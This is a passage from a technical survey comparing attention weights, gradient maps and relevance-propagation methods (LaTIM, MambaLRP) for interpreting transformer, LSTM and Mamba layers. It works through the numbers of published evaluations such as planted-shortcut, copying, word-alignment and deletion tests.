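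Pascual and colleagues treat attention as the reference. In their view, the weights describe exactly how information flows within a head, so a high correlation validates the gradient. They attribute the remaining gap to the gradient being a first-order approximation. Since the correlation would be exactly 1 with the weights held fixed, the gap must come specifically from the effect that tokens have on the weights through their keys and queries. The experiment shows that in BERT's trained heads this effect is usually too small to change the ranking much, which does not follow from the algebra alone.

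The result may not carry over fully to newer transformers. Ferrando and colleagues note that early transformers normalised vectors at the end of each block, while modern ones do so at the start. The vectors entering a layer are therefore already normalised in BERT but not in Ren and colleagues' models. Each column of the map for those models therefore has its own scale, which could lower the agreement.

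### Mixing across layers

The close agreement disappears when the gradient goes back to the network's input instead of the layer's own input:

| Gradient with respect to | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's own input | Above 0.85 in 90% of heads | Above 0.95 in 75% of heads |
| The network's input | Below 0.5 in most heads after four layers; median below 0.25 in the last four layers | Median below 0.7 by layer 3 and below 0.25 in the last layer |

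Attention and gradients differ because earlier layers have already mixed context into each vector, and only the gradient traces that context back to the original words. They can even differ in whether they give more weight to earlier or later tokens. Pascual and colleagues found that attention heads in BERT's early layers favor earlier tokens and those in its later layers favor later tokens, with the same trend in German and Arabic versions. But after layer 4, the gradients with respect to the network's input are spread fairly evenly in both directions, because the later tokens' vectors already contain earlier context.

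Brunner and colleagues used 408 sentence pairs to measure how much a token's own input still contributes at its position after this mixing. After the first layer, it accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total gradient length there. The share fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. Examples averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still about six times an equal share. A token's own input was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but another token contributed more at 30% of positions in the last two layers.

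A token's vector can identify its original word even when that word accounts for only a small share of the gradient. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict a token's input vector from its vector in a later layer, then picked the closest match among the tokens in the same example. Even in the last layer, the match was correct 93% of the time. Labeling a position in a deep attention matrix with its original word is therefore reasonable, as long as the reader remembers that the vector responds mostly to other words.

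Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to account for mixing with attention weights alone. It averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R=\tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(A^{(l)}+I\big).$$

Suppose token 1 attends only to itself, while token 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.4 in the first layer and 0.8 in the second. Averaging each attention matrix with the identity halves these weights to 0.2 and 0.4. Token 2's final vector then draws $0.4+0.6\times0.2=0.52$ of its content from token 1, with 0.4 coming directly in the second layer and 0.12 carried over from the first.

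Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, and it leaves out the feed-forward networks. Ferrando and colleagues report that it has been criticized for simplistic assumptions, but also that methods combining it with better scores for each layer did well against gradient and perturbation methods on text-classification benchmarks. More recent work tries to write the model's output as a sum of linear transformations of the input tokens.

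Multiplying gradient interaction maps across layers in the same way would be a mistake. If a token affects an output through two routes, with effects of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, its total effect is zero, but multiplying maps of absolute values would give 1. Backpropagating directly to the network's input avoids this problem by keeping the signs until the end.

### Different weights with the same output

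Different attention weights can also give the same output. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2. Brunner and colleagues prove that such alternatives generally exist whenever the number of tokens exceeds the number of features in the head by at least two. The value vectors are then linearly dependent, so some changes to the weights cancel out in the output. In DeiT-Tiny, with 197 tokens and 64 features per head, each row of weights could change in at least $197-64-1=132$ independent directions without affecting the head's output. BERT's heads also have 64 features, so Pascual and colleagues limited their inputs to 64 tokens to rule this out.

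But two sets of weights that give the same output for one input can give different outputs when the values change. If the second value in the example rises by 0.1 and the weights stay fixed, the output rises by 0.05 with the first set and doesn't change with the second. The gradient with respect to that value therefore differs between the two sets, even though the original output is the same. The proof undermines the claim that an output required a particular set of weights, but it doesn't show that the weights are meaningless.

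Brunner and colleagues remove the component of each attention row that cancels out and so does not affect the output. The remainder is the effective attention, which may include negative weights. In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for inputs below 64 tokens and increasingly different for longer ones. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective attention lacked two prominent peaks found in the ordinary weights, one on the separator token (which marks the end of a sentence) in the middle layers and one on punctuation in the last few layers.

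### Sink tokens and value-weighted attention

Tokens such as the separator are called attention sinks because they can receive a large share of the attention while adding little to the output. A common explanation is that each row of weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Putting it on a token with a value vector close to zero has little effect on the output.

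Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector:

$$\lVert A_{ij}v_j\rVert=A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert.$$

Suppose a sink and two other tokens have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and value vectors with lengths of 0.1, 2 and 3. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives scores of 0.07, 0.4 and 0.3, so the sink's share falls from 70% to 9%. Ferrando and colleagues describe a refinement that measures the length after the head's final projection, which accounts for how much the projection stretches or shrinks each vector. Another refinement scores each weighted vector by how close it is to the attention output.

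The gradient interaction map does not make this correction. With the weights fixed and the input normalised, the three tokens' scores are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.2 : 0.1, whatever the lengths of their values, because a small change in any token changes its value at the same rate. The keys can alter these scores, but Pascual and colleagues' correlations suggest that they seldom change the ranking much. The map and the attention matrix can therefore agree closely on a sink and both overstate its contribution.

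For a layer without attention, the counterpart of value-weighted attention is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying the Jacobian block by the token's normalised vector. This score is a better choice than the map for finding which tokens supplied an output's content.

However, a sink still affects the output even when its value is zero. Removing it from the row raises the other two weights from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33, which more than triples the head's output.

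It isn't settled that the separator in BERT acts only as a sink. Pascual and colleagues found that heads focused on special tokens such as the separator have gradients spread over many of the original words. They concluded that the separator stores general context, which these heads then retrieve. But they divide every row by its total, so a head that retrieves almost nothing could show the same spread as one that retrieves a lot. Effective attention can't resolve the question for their examples either, because it barely differs from ordinary attention at those lengths. Measuring the separator's value vector would help, because if it is close to zero, the heads can't be retrieving much context from it.

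### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known comparisons of gradients and attention concern older models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied models with a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions. The attention layer computes one row of weights over the LSTM's outputs, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average.

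They compared the weights with the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, holding the attention weights fixed. Because they differentiated with respect to the entry that selects the word from the vocabulary, their score is the absolute value of gradient × input for the word's vector. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of token pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order. They also removed one word at a time and compared the change in the prediction with the attention weights. For comparison, they repeated the analysis with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately:

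| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | Separate words, gradient | LSTM, word removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Anaemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The ranges cover different predicted classes. Kendall's correlation tends to be lower than Spearman's for the same data (for normally distributed scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.72), but this difference can't explain values near 0.1.

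The difference between the encoders can explain the low correlations. In the LSTM, each vector that receives an attention weight already contains information from other words, while the gradient is taken with respect to the words themselves. Attention and gradients agree much more closely in an encoder without that mixing. Jain and Wallace suggest this explanation, and it fits Pascual and colleagues' results for BERT, where agreement was high within a layer and low across many. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence against a gradient map that covers only one layer.

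Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights and found that predictions often hardly changed. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. They often found weights that differed almost as much as two distributions can. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception, where a few telling words seem to decide the positive cases.

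Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed this second argument. Using the same kind of LSTM, they first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On the two news-topic tasks, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01. Attention hardly matters in these tasks, so it is unsurprising that alternative weights work too. But on the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

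Their other objection was that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, with no model that would produce them. So they trained complete models to match the original predictions with different attention. Such models exist, but their weights differ less from the originals than the weights chosen text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simple classifier that sees every word separately:

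| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's attention weights helped in every task, while the alternative weights did worse than equal ones in both film-review tasks. The original weights evidently contain useful information about which words matter. But a second model can make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights, so the disagreement is partly about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a plausible explanation doesn't have to be, although they accept that alternative weights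 should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained classifiers with recurrent, convolutional or no encoders, then set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. In hierarchical recurrent models, which apply attention to words and then to sentences, they zeroed either the highest sentence weight or a random one. Neither change altered the predicted class in 84–90% of documents, depending on the dataset.

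They then removed items in order until the prediction changed, ranking them either by attention weight or by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in more than half of the test documents. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often worked slightly better. This is direct evidence that gradients rank items better than attention weights do, but the gradient had an advantage because it was computed from the same decision that the removals were meant to change. It was also a gradient with respect to attention weights, which a layer without attention doesn't have.

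Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to show a developer which input words mattered to a prediction. They argue that saliency methods do this directly and cover the whole path from the words to the output, whereas attention covers one point along it. Computing a gradient takes only one extra backward pass. They don't endorse a particular saliency method, and they consider the study of what attention does inside a model worthwhile in its own right.

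Their argument gives little support to a gradient interaction map. The map covers only the path from a layer's input to a head's output, so it lacks the full coverage for which they prefer saliency. It is closer to attention in what it can explain. Even if the map agreed well with attention, that might not help users. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention doesn't work as an explanation.

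### From transformers to layers without attention

Most of these measurements date from 2019 and 2020. In work from 2026, researchers correlated attention with Jacobian norms in newer language models, but Pascual and colleagues' figures for individual heads come from a bidirectional model with inputs of at most 64 tokens. Much longer inputs have many more tokens with tiny weights, and the ranking of those tokens may be less stable.

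A larger difficulty is that transformers already have attention matrices, so they don't need the substitute. BERT's correlations are high because its keys and queries have only a modest effect on the gradient, and we cannot infer from these correlations how large the corresponding effects are in Mamba or LSTM layers.

Ren and colleagues' comparison would still benefit from gradient maps of the original DeiT models. If those maps differed from DeiT's own attention as much as the Mamba maps do, the switch from attention to gradients could by itself explain the apparent difference between architectures. If they differed much less, the architectures would be the more likely cause.

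When gradients and attention disagree about a token, the disagreement alone doesn't show that either is wrong. Choosing between their rankings for a particular purpose requires a third measurement, such as Serrano and Smith's removal test, which checks whether the predicted class changes.

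## Tests on tasks where the right answer is known

Researchers can choose between two maps by testing them on a task where they already know which tokens matter. If a model has learned to copy a string, its output at each step has to depend on the matching token in the original, so a good map should give that token a high score. Researchers have run such tests with arithmetic problems, hand-built networks, ordinary text with planted clues, and translated sentences in which people have marked the matching words.

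None of the tests below includes Ren and colleagues' map. Several include a plain gradient taken through the whole network, but the most detailed test on Mamba layers includes no plain gradient.

### Scoring a map against known answers

Suppose an output depends on two of ten tokens, and a map ranks those two first and fifth. The common measures then give these values:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value here |
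|---|---|---|
| AUC (area under the curve) | Pair every correct token with every wrong one, and take the share of pairs in which the correct token ranks higher | 13/16 ≈ 0.81 |
| Average precision | At each correct token, take the share of tokens so far that are correct, then average these shares | (1 + 2/5)/2 = 0.70 |
| Recall at K | Share of the correct tokens that appear in the top K | 0.50 for K = 2 |
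| Precision at K | Share of the top K tokens that are correct | 0.50 for K = 2 |
| Mean rank | Places down the ranking needed to find every correct token, averaged over texts | 5 for this text |

A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5. When correct pairs are rare, AUC can be high even if the top-ranked pairs are wrong. Suppose a map covers 1,000 token pairs, of which 10 are correct, and ranks 50 wrong pairs above all 10. The AUC is 0.95, because each correct pair outranks 940 of the 990 wrong ones, but the average precision is 0.10 and none of the top ten pairs is correct.

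Translation tests use the alignment error rate, or AER. Annotators link words in one language to words in the other and mark each link as sure or merely possible. The researcher turns the map into links too, for example by linking each output word to its highest-scoring input word. If $L$ is the set of links from the map, $S$ the sure links, and $P$ the sure and possible links together, then

$$\mathrm{AER}=1-\frac{|L\cap S|+|L\cap P|}{|L|+|S|}.$$

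Suppose annotators mark four sure links and two possible ones, and the map gives five links: three sure, one possible and one wrong. The AER, for which lower is better, is $1-(3+4)/(5+4)\approx0.22$.

### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted special tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that these tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token means class 0 and another means class 1. In a harder version, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is also present. In the last version, both class tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

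They mixed these texts with ordinary ones, trained a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on the result, and checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts with inserted tokens, accuracy was at least 99.7%. Models trained only on ordinary texts scored 50%, which is chance. The inserted tokens must therefore have decided the predictions. The table gives precision at K, with K equal to the number of inserted tokens that matter:

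| Model and rule | Absolute gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, single token | 0.29–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| LSTM, token in context | 0.50–0.53 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LSTM, ordered pair | 0.51–0.55 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.80–0.95 |
| BERT, single token | 0.99 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.69–0.99 |
| BERT, token in context | 0.87–0.99 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.50–0.62 |
| BERT, ordered pair | 0.96–1.00 | 0.31–0.50 | 0.47–0.71 |

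The ranges cover three datasets. The absolute gradient adds up absolute derivatives over each token's features, as Ren and colleagues' map does, but it uses derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to the word embeddings. The integrated gradients use a zero baseline for the LSTM and a placeholder token for BERT. On the LSTM datasets, a random ranking had a precision of at most 0.10.

On BERT, the plain gradient almost always found the planted tokens. On the LSTM, it found only about half of them when two tokens mattered, and the missed token could rank far below the top. In full film reviews of roughly 200 tokens, the mean rank on the LSTM was 22 for the token in context and 51 for the ordered pair, compared with 2 on BERT. The value of 0.29 for a single token is a milder failure, since the planted token's mean rank in that dataset was 2.

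A plain gradient that works on a transformer can evidently fail on an LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. A map of one token mixer excludes the residual connection, so it would lack this advantage, although it also covers a much shallower computation. Gradients fading over distance are probably not the main cause of the LSTM's failure, because the classifier has an attention layer on top that receives the LSTM's output at every position.

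Gradient × input beat the absolute gradient on the LSTM in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. It did worse on the token-in-context rule in full film reviews, where its mean rank was 212, compared with 161 for a random ranking. Gradient × input keeps the sign, so a token that counts against the prediction drops to the bottom of the ranking even if it is essential to the rule.

Layer normalisation may explain why gradient × input did so badly on BERT. BERT normalises its input embeddings, which leaves gradient × input close to zero if the gradient is taken with respect to the embeddings before that step. Two other results fit this explanation. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave the same precision as gradient × input, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. That would happen if the length of the input vectors didn't affect the model's output, because shrinking them all would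 then change the size of the gradients but not their direction. Averaging a token's signed derivatives gave a precision of only 0.34–0.46, and normalisation would also make that average close to zero.

### Arithmetic and hand-built networks

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) tested 50 LSTMs trained to add two numbers in a sequence. The gradient × input score of each number had a correlation above 0.999 with the number itself. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) points out that a model must track the order of the numbers to subtract them, but not to add them. Gradient × input also passed the subtraction test, with correlations of about 0.98 for the first number and −0.99 for the second.

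A plain gradient can't pass either test, because it measures sensitivity, and the derivative of $a+b$ with respect to $a$ is always 1. A low score would therefore not mean that the gradient had missed a dependence.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of small LSTMs by hand, so that how they work is known. One network decides whether a string has more a's than b's by adding a fixed amount to a counter for each a and subtracting it for each b. Every symbol should therefore get a score of the same nonzero size, but the plain gradient scored them all zero. Each symbol enters as a vector with one entry for a and one for b, and the derivatives for the two entries are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added, as Hao did. Adding their absolute values, as Ren and colleagues' map does, would give every symbol the same positive score.

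Taking absolute values would not help with Hao's bracket network, which predicts the next closing bracket. The last unclosed bracket determines the answer, but the network's tanh is so saturated that the gradients are practically zero everywhere.

Two more of Hao's networks detect whether a string contains any of four patterns, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. Both give the right answer for every string, but one keeps counts and the other steps through a fixed set of states. For the counting network, gradient scores were mostly higher for symbols near the end of the string. For the state-based network, only the last symbol had a nonzero score. The relevant symbols are the same for both networks, so the difference comes from how they work.

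Hao also repeatedly removed the highest-scoring symbol until no pattern was left. On the counting network, this meant removing 97.8% of the string with the plain gradient, 96.1% with a random ranking and 47.5% with integrated gradients. The best possible result was 42.7%. The networks have extremely saturated gates by design, so these results show that a gradient can fail completely in an LSTM, but not how often this happens after ordinary training.

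*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) also found problems with trained networks. It planted informative features in synthetic data for recurrent, convolutional and transformer models, and saliency methods generally failed to identify the important features over time. The paper attributes this mainly to confusing when something important happened with which feature carried it. Scoring the time steps first, then the features within each step, improved the maps substantially. A gradient interaction map adds up each token's features and only has to rank the tokens, so it may avoid part of this problem.

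### Word links in translation

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention and gradients with human word links. They made translation models produce the human translation and calculated the gradient of each output word's probability with respect to the embedding of each source word. The table gives the AER for German and English, in percent, after combining the links from both translation directions:

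| Model | Attention | Absolute gradient | Absolute gradient with SmoothGrad | Gradient × input | Gradient × input with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 37.5 | 35.3 | 39.3 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| LSTM | 36.9 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 38.6 | 23.7 |
| Transformer | 42.3 | 43.7 | 30.3 | 77.4 | 29.0 |

All three models have attention between the source and the translation. In the LSTM, the absolute gradient had a lower error than attention in all nine comparisons across three language pairs, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. In the transformer, the gradient had a lower error for Romanian and English (35.5 against 43.3) but a higher one for French and English (39.9 against 33.8). The plain gradient was therefore a reasonable substitute for attention in this task, but mainly because attention made many errors.

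The transformer's gradients appear noisy. SmoothGrad cut the error of gradient × input from 77.4 to 29.0, while smoothing the attention weights in the same way raised their error from 42.3 to 48.6. An analyst who tests only the unsmoothed gradient could wrongly conclude that the model has learned no usable word links.

Ding and colleagues also note that the model calculates its attention weights before it chooses an output word, so the weights are the same whether the next word is "dog" or "house", although the two should link to different source words. Their gradient avoids this problem because it is computed from the probability of a particular word. Ren and colleagues' map still has the problem because it is computed from the features of a head, without using the chosen word.

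Human links are only an approximate answer for this purpose. They mark which words correspond in meaning, but a model may need other source words to choose a verb form or settle an ambiguity. A map that correctly showed this dependence would have a higher AER.

### LaTIM: splitting a Mamba layer's output by token

*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) reports the most detailed of these tests on Mamba. Its method, LaTIM, splits a layer's output for token $i$ into one vector for each input token $j$. Unlike the implicit attention matrix, these vectors include the content that each token supplied.

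The split follows the layer from input to output. The short convolution mixes each token with a few earlier ones, so its output at position $m$ is a sum of parts $p_{mj}$, one for each token $j$ in its window (plus a bias). Each part then goes through the SiLU activation, the recurrence, the output gate and the final projection:

$$T_i(x_j)=W_o^{\top}\Big[z_i\odot\sum_m\tilde\alpha_{im}\odot\mathrm{SiLU}(p_{mj})\Big].$$

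Here $m$ runs over the positions up to $i$ whose convolution window includes token $j$. The vector $\tilde\alpha_{im}$ holds the implicit attention weight for each channel, plus a direct connection that skips the recurrence when $m=i$. The vector $z_i$ holds the computed gate values, and $W_o$ is the final projection. Mamba-2 has an extra normalisation, and LaTIM holds its computed scale factors fixed.

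The formula is approximate because the layer applies SiLU to the sum of the parts, while LaTIM applies it to each part separately. For parts of 2 and −1, the layer computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(1)\approx0.73$, but LaTIM's values add up to $1.76-0.27=1.49$. Pitorro and Treviso also tried Taylor approximations of SiLU, which gave larger errors. Zimerman and colleagues avoid this error by holding the sigmoid at its computed value. Both parts are then multiplied by 0.731, giving 1.46 and −0.73, which add up to 0.73.

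A map needs one number per pair, so each vector must be reduced to a single number. The ℓ2 variant uses the length of $T_i(x_j)$. The ALTI variant subtracts the vector from the output and measures how much smaller the output becomes, scoring the token zero if the output grows. ALTI-Logit combines all layers and measures how much each token raises the score of the predicted word. In an attention layer, the ℓ2 variant would correspond to value-weighted attention measured after the final projection, so it estimates contribution, not sensitivity.

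#### Copying

Pitorro and Treviso trained models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. They then scored each method's map against the expected links between the original tokens and their copies:

| Method | Mamba-1 AUC | Mamba-1 average precision | Mamba-1 recall at K | Mamba-2 AUC | Mamba-2 average precision | Mamba-2 recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
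| Implicit attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| LaTIM (ℓ2) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| LaTIM (ALTI) | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In Mamba-2, the ℓ2 variant clearly beat implicit attention on all three measures, but the gap was much smaller in Mamba-1. The comparison also included MambaLRP, which propagates relevance scores backwards through the network and had an AUC of 0.40 in Mamba-1, and a second method by Ali and colleagues, which did about as well as implicit attention. The experiment shows that implicit attention can miss dependencies that another method finds. It did not include a plain gradient map, so it gives no evidence on whether a gradient map would find them.

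The scores also depend on which links count as correct. If each token in the copy were linked only to its counterpart in the original, the links would form a single diagonal in the map. Pitorro and Treviso also counted the two neighbouring diagonals as correct, because their maps showed that the models had learned a pattern slightly off the centre. A shift of one position is natural, since a language model that has just read the fifth copied token has to output the sixth. But they defined the correct answer partly from the maps they were testing.

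Links on all three diagonals count as correct, so an accurate map of a layer that read from only one diagonal would highlight only about a third of them. The recall of 0.27–0.36 for LaTIM in Mamba-1 could therefore mean either that the maps are poor or that they accurately show such a layer.

#### Translation and the exact variant

Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million and 370 million parameters for translation. On German sentences with word links annotated by humans, the ℓ2 variant had an alignment error rate (AER) of 0.44–0.52, compared with 0.84–0.85 for implicit attention. On two larger sets with links from an automatic alignment tool, the ℓ2 variant had an AER of 0.35–0.49, compared with 0.69–0.80 for implicit attention.

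These figures are for the best layer of each model, and someone without reference links wouldn't know which layer that is. Methods that cover the whole model don't require choosing a layer. Of these, MambaLRP had an AER of 0.47–0.50 for Mamba-1 on the human links, nearly as low as that of the ℓ2 variant's best layer, while ALTI-Logit had 0.68–0.69.

To find out how much the SiLU approximation matters, Pitorro and Treviso removed the activation from a pretrained Mamba-2 model and trained it further. Without SiLU, the vectors $T_i(x_j)$ add up to the layer's output with no approximation error:

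| Activation | Average error, first 16 layers | Average error, last 16 layers | AER | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 83.4 |
| SiLU, with further training | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 83.6 |
| ReLU | 0.35 | 1.07 | 0.51 | 82.8 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 83.3 |

COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, where higher is better. The exact model had the same AER as the SiLU model with further training, and translated almost as well. The approximation is therefore probably not the main source of LaTIM's alignment errors. Developers could also get exact token contributions with little loss in translation quality, at least at this model size.

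#### Retrieval

In the retrieval test, Mamba-2 models read a long text containing a number for each of several named keys and had to return the number for one key. With two keys in 1,024 tokens, the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was right 81.7% of the time when asked about the first key and 43.6% when asked about the second. LaTIM's maps consistently showed more weight on the first key, which fits this bias.

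In one example, a model with 370 million parameters returned the number for the wrong key. LaTIM highlighted both the number it returned and the correct one, while implicit attention also highlighted misleading words such as "mentioned". Pitorro and Treviso judged these maps by eye and did not score them. A score would have been hard to define, because a faithful map of a wrong answer should show what the model used rather than what it should have used.

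### When the expected answer is wrong for the model

Even when a model gives the right output, knowing which input tokens matter isn't enough to determine what a map of one layer should show. Suppose a planted token is at position 7, and the second layer copies its information to position 8. If the fifth layer reads it from there, a correct map of that layer highlights position 8, but its score drops because it misses position 7. The checks by Bastings and colleagues show that the whole model depends on the planted tokens, but not where each layer reads the information. An analyst could test a single-layer map by training a model with only one token mixer, or by replacing individual vectors at the layer's input and seeing which replacements change the layer's output.

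Redundant clues cause a different problem. In Hao's pattern task, the string "aacb" contains an "a" followed by a "b", and either "a" is enough to complete the pattern. Removing just one doesn't change the answer, so a method that removes one symbol at a time may score both as zero, even though the answer depends on at least one being there. Zero is correct if the analyst wants to know the effect of changing one token, but wrong if the analyst wants to know which tokens supplied the evidence.

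A method that succeeds on a small or simple task may also fail on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient × input had perfect precision for single planted tokens, but its precision fell as low as 0.35 when a second token mattered. The copying models have 13 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and one layer started from weights chosen to make copying easier. A large hybrid language model may spread copying over several recurrent and attention layers. Each result in the shortcut study comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

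Not all of the more recent work on state-space models uses planted answers. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) evaluates attribution for an image model by replacing pixels with the mean colour and measuring the effect, which does not require specifying the correct pixels in advance.

The copying models would still be a good test of the gradient map itself. Changing a token in the original has to change its copy, so sensitivity and contribution should point to the same token unless the layer's output is locally flat. A sequence has only 101 tokens, including the separator, so a map takes 101 backward passes per head. An analyst could compare the full gradient, the fixed-weight gradient and LaTIM's ℓ2 score in the same layer, using vector replacements to determine which positions affect its output.

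## Tests that remove or change tokens in trained models

For an ordinary photograph or film review, nobody knows in advance which tokens a model uses. Researchers can still test a map by using it to rank the tokens, removing them in that order and measuring how fast the output changes. If the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked tokens changes the output quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked ones hardly changes it.

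### How removal tests score a ranking

A deletion test starts from the complete input and removes tokens step by step. Researchers usually run it in both directions, record the output after each step and calculate the area under each curve. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, mask the input in steps of 10%, record the logit of the predicted class and subtract one area from the other:

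$$\Delta A=A_{\text{least relevant first}}-A_{\text{most relevant first}}.$$

Suppose three tokens add 4, 2 and 0 to a logit of 6. With the correct ranking, the logit changes as follows:

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Least relevant first | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.33 |

The score is 2.67. A map that swaps the top two tokens scores 1.33, and a map that reverses the whole order scores −2.67. Random rankings average zero, so a negative score is worse than guessing.

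An insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores tokens, beginning with the top-ranked one. If it covers the whole range, it gives the same result as a full-range test that removes tokens from the lowest-ranked up. In a three-token input, for example, restoring the top token leaves the same input as removing the bottom two.

The score is measured in logits, and the scale of logits differs between models, so the score can be used to compare maps of one model but not to compare different models.

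### Relevance conservation in a Mamba block

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues propose MambaLRP, a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) method. LRP methods distribute the output score backwards through the layers until every input feature has a share. Their guiding rule is conservation, which requires the shares at a layer's input, $\mathcal R(x)$, to add up to the same total as the shares at its output, $\mathcal R(y)$.

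The basic form of LRP is equivalent to gradient × input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied it to Mamba and found that the sum of the relevance scores changes at the SiLU activation, the selective recurrence and the output gate.

SiLU computes $y=x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If $f$ is the model's output score, the product rule gives

$$x\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=y\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2.$$

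The last term breaks conservation. For $f=y$ and $x=2$, the output is 1.76 but gradient × input is 2.18. At $x=-1$, the output is −0.27 and gradient × input is only −0.07. The fix is to write

$$y=x\,[\sigma(x)]_{\text{cst}},$$

where the bracket marks a value that backpropagation treats as a constant. The model's output stays the same, but the extra term disappears.

In the recurrence, the current token and the old state feed into the new state, and the old state also produces the previous output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues first append the current token to the state, which changes no outputs but lets them treat the read strength as a function of the state. With $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ for the decay, write strength and read strength, as in the first section, the combined relevance of the token and the old state exceeds that of the new state and the previous output by

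$$\varepsilon_t=\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f}{\partial p}\left(x_t\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_t}+h_{t-1}\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_{t-1}}\right),$$

where $p$ runs over $a_t$, $b_t$ and the previous step's $c_{t-1}$. This excess arises because the parameters depend on the tokens. The fix treats all three as constants:

$$h_t=[a_t]_{\text{cst}}\,h_{t-1}+[b_t]_{\text{cst}}\,x_t,\qquad y_t=[c_t]_{\text{cst}}\,h_t.$$

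Implicit attention uses the same step, so within the recurrence, MambaLRP's relevance is the implicit weight times the input. In the earlier three-token example, these products are the contributions that added up to the actual state, whereas the gradient × input values did not.

The output gate multiplies the recurrence's output $z_A$ by a second quantity, $z_B$, which the layer computes from the current token alone. Once the other two fixes are in place, each factor passes back the full relevance of the product:

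$$x\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=y\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}+y\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

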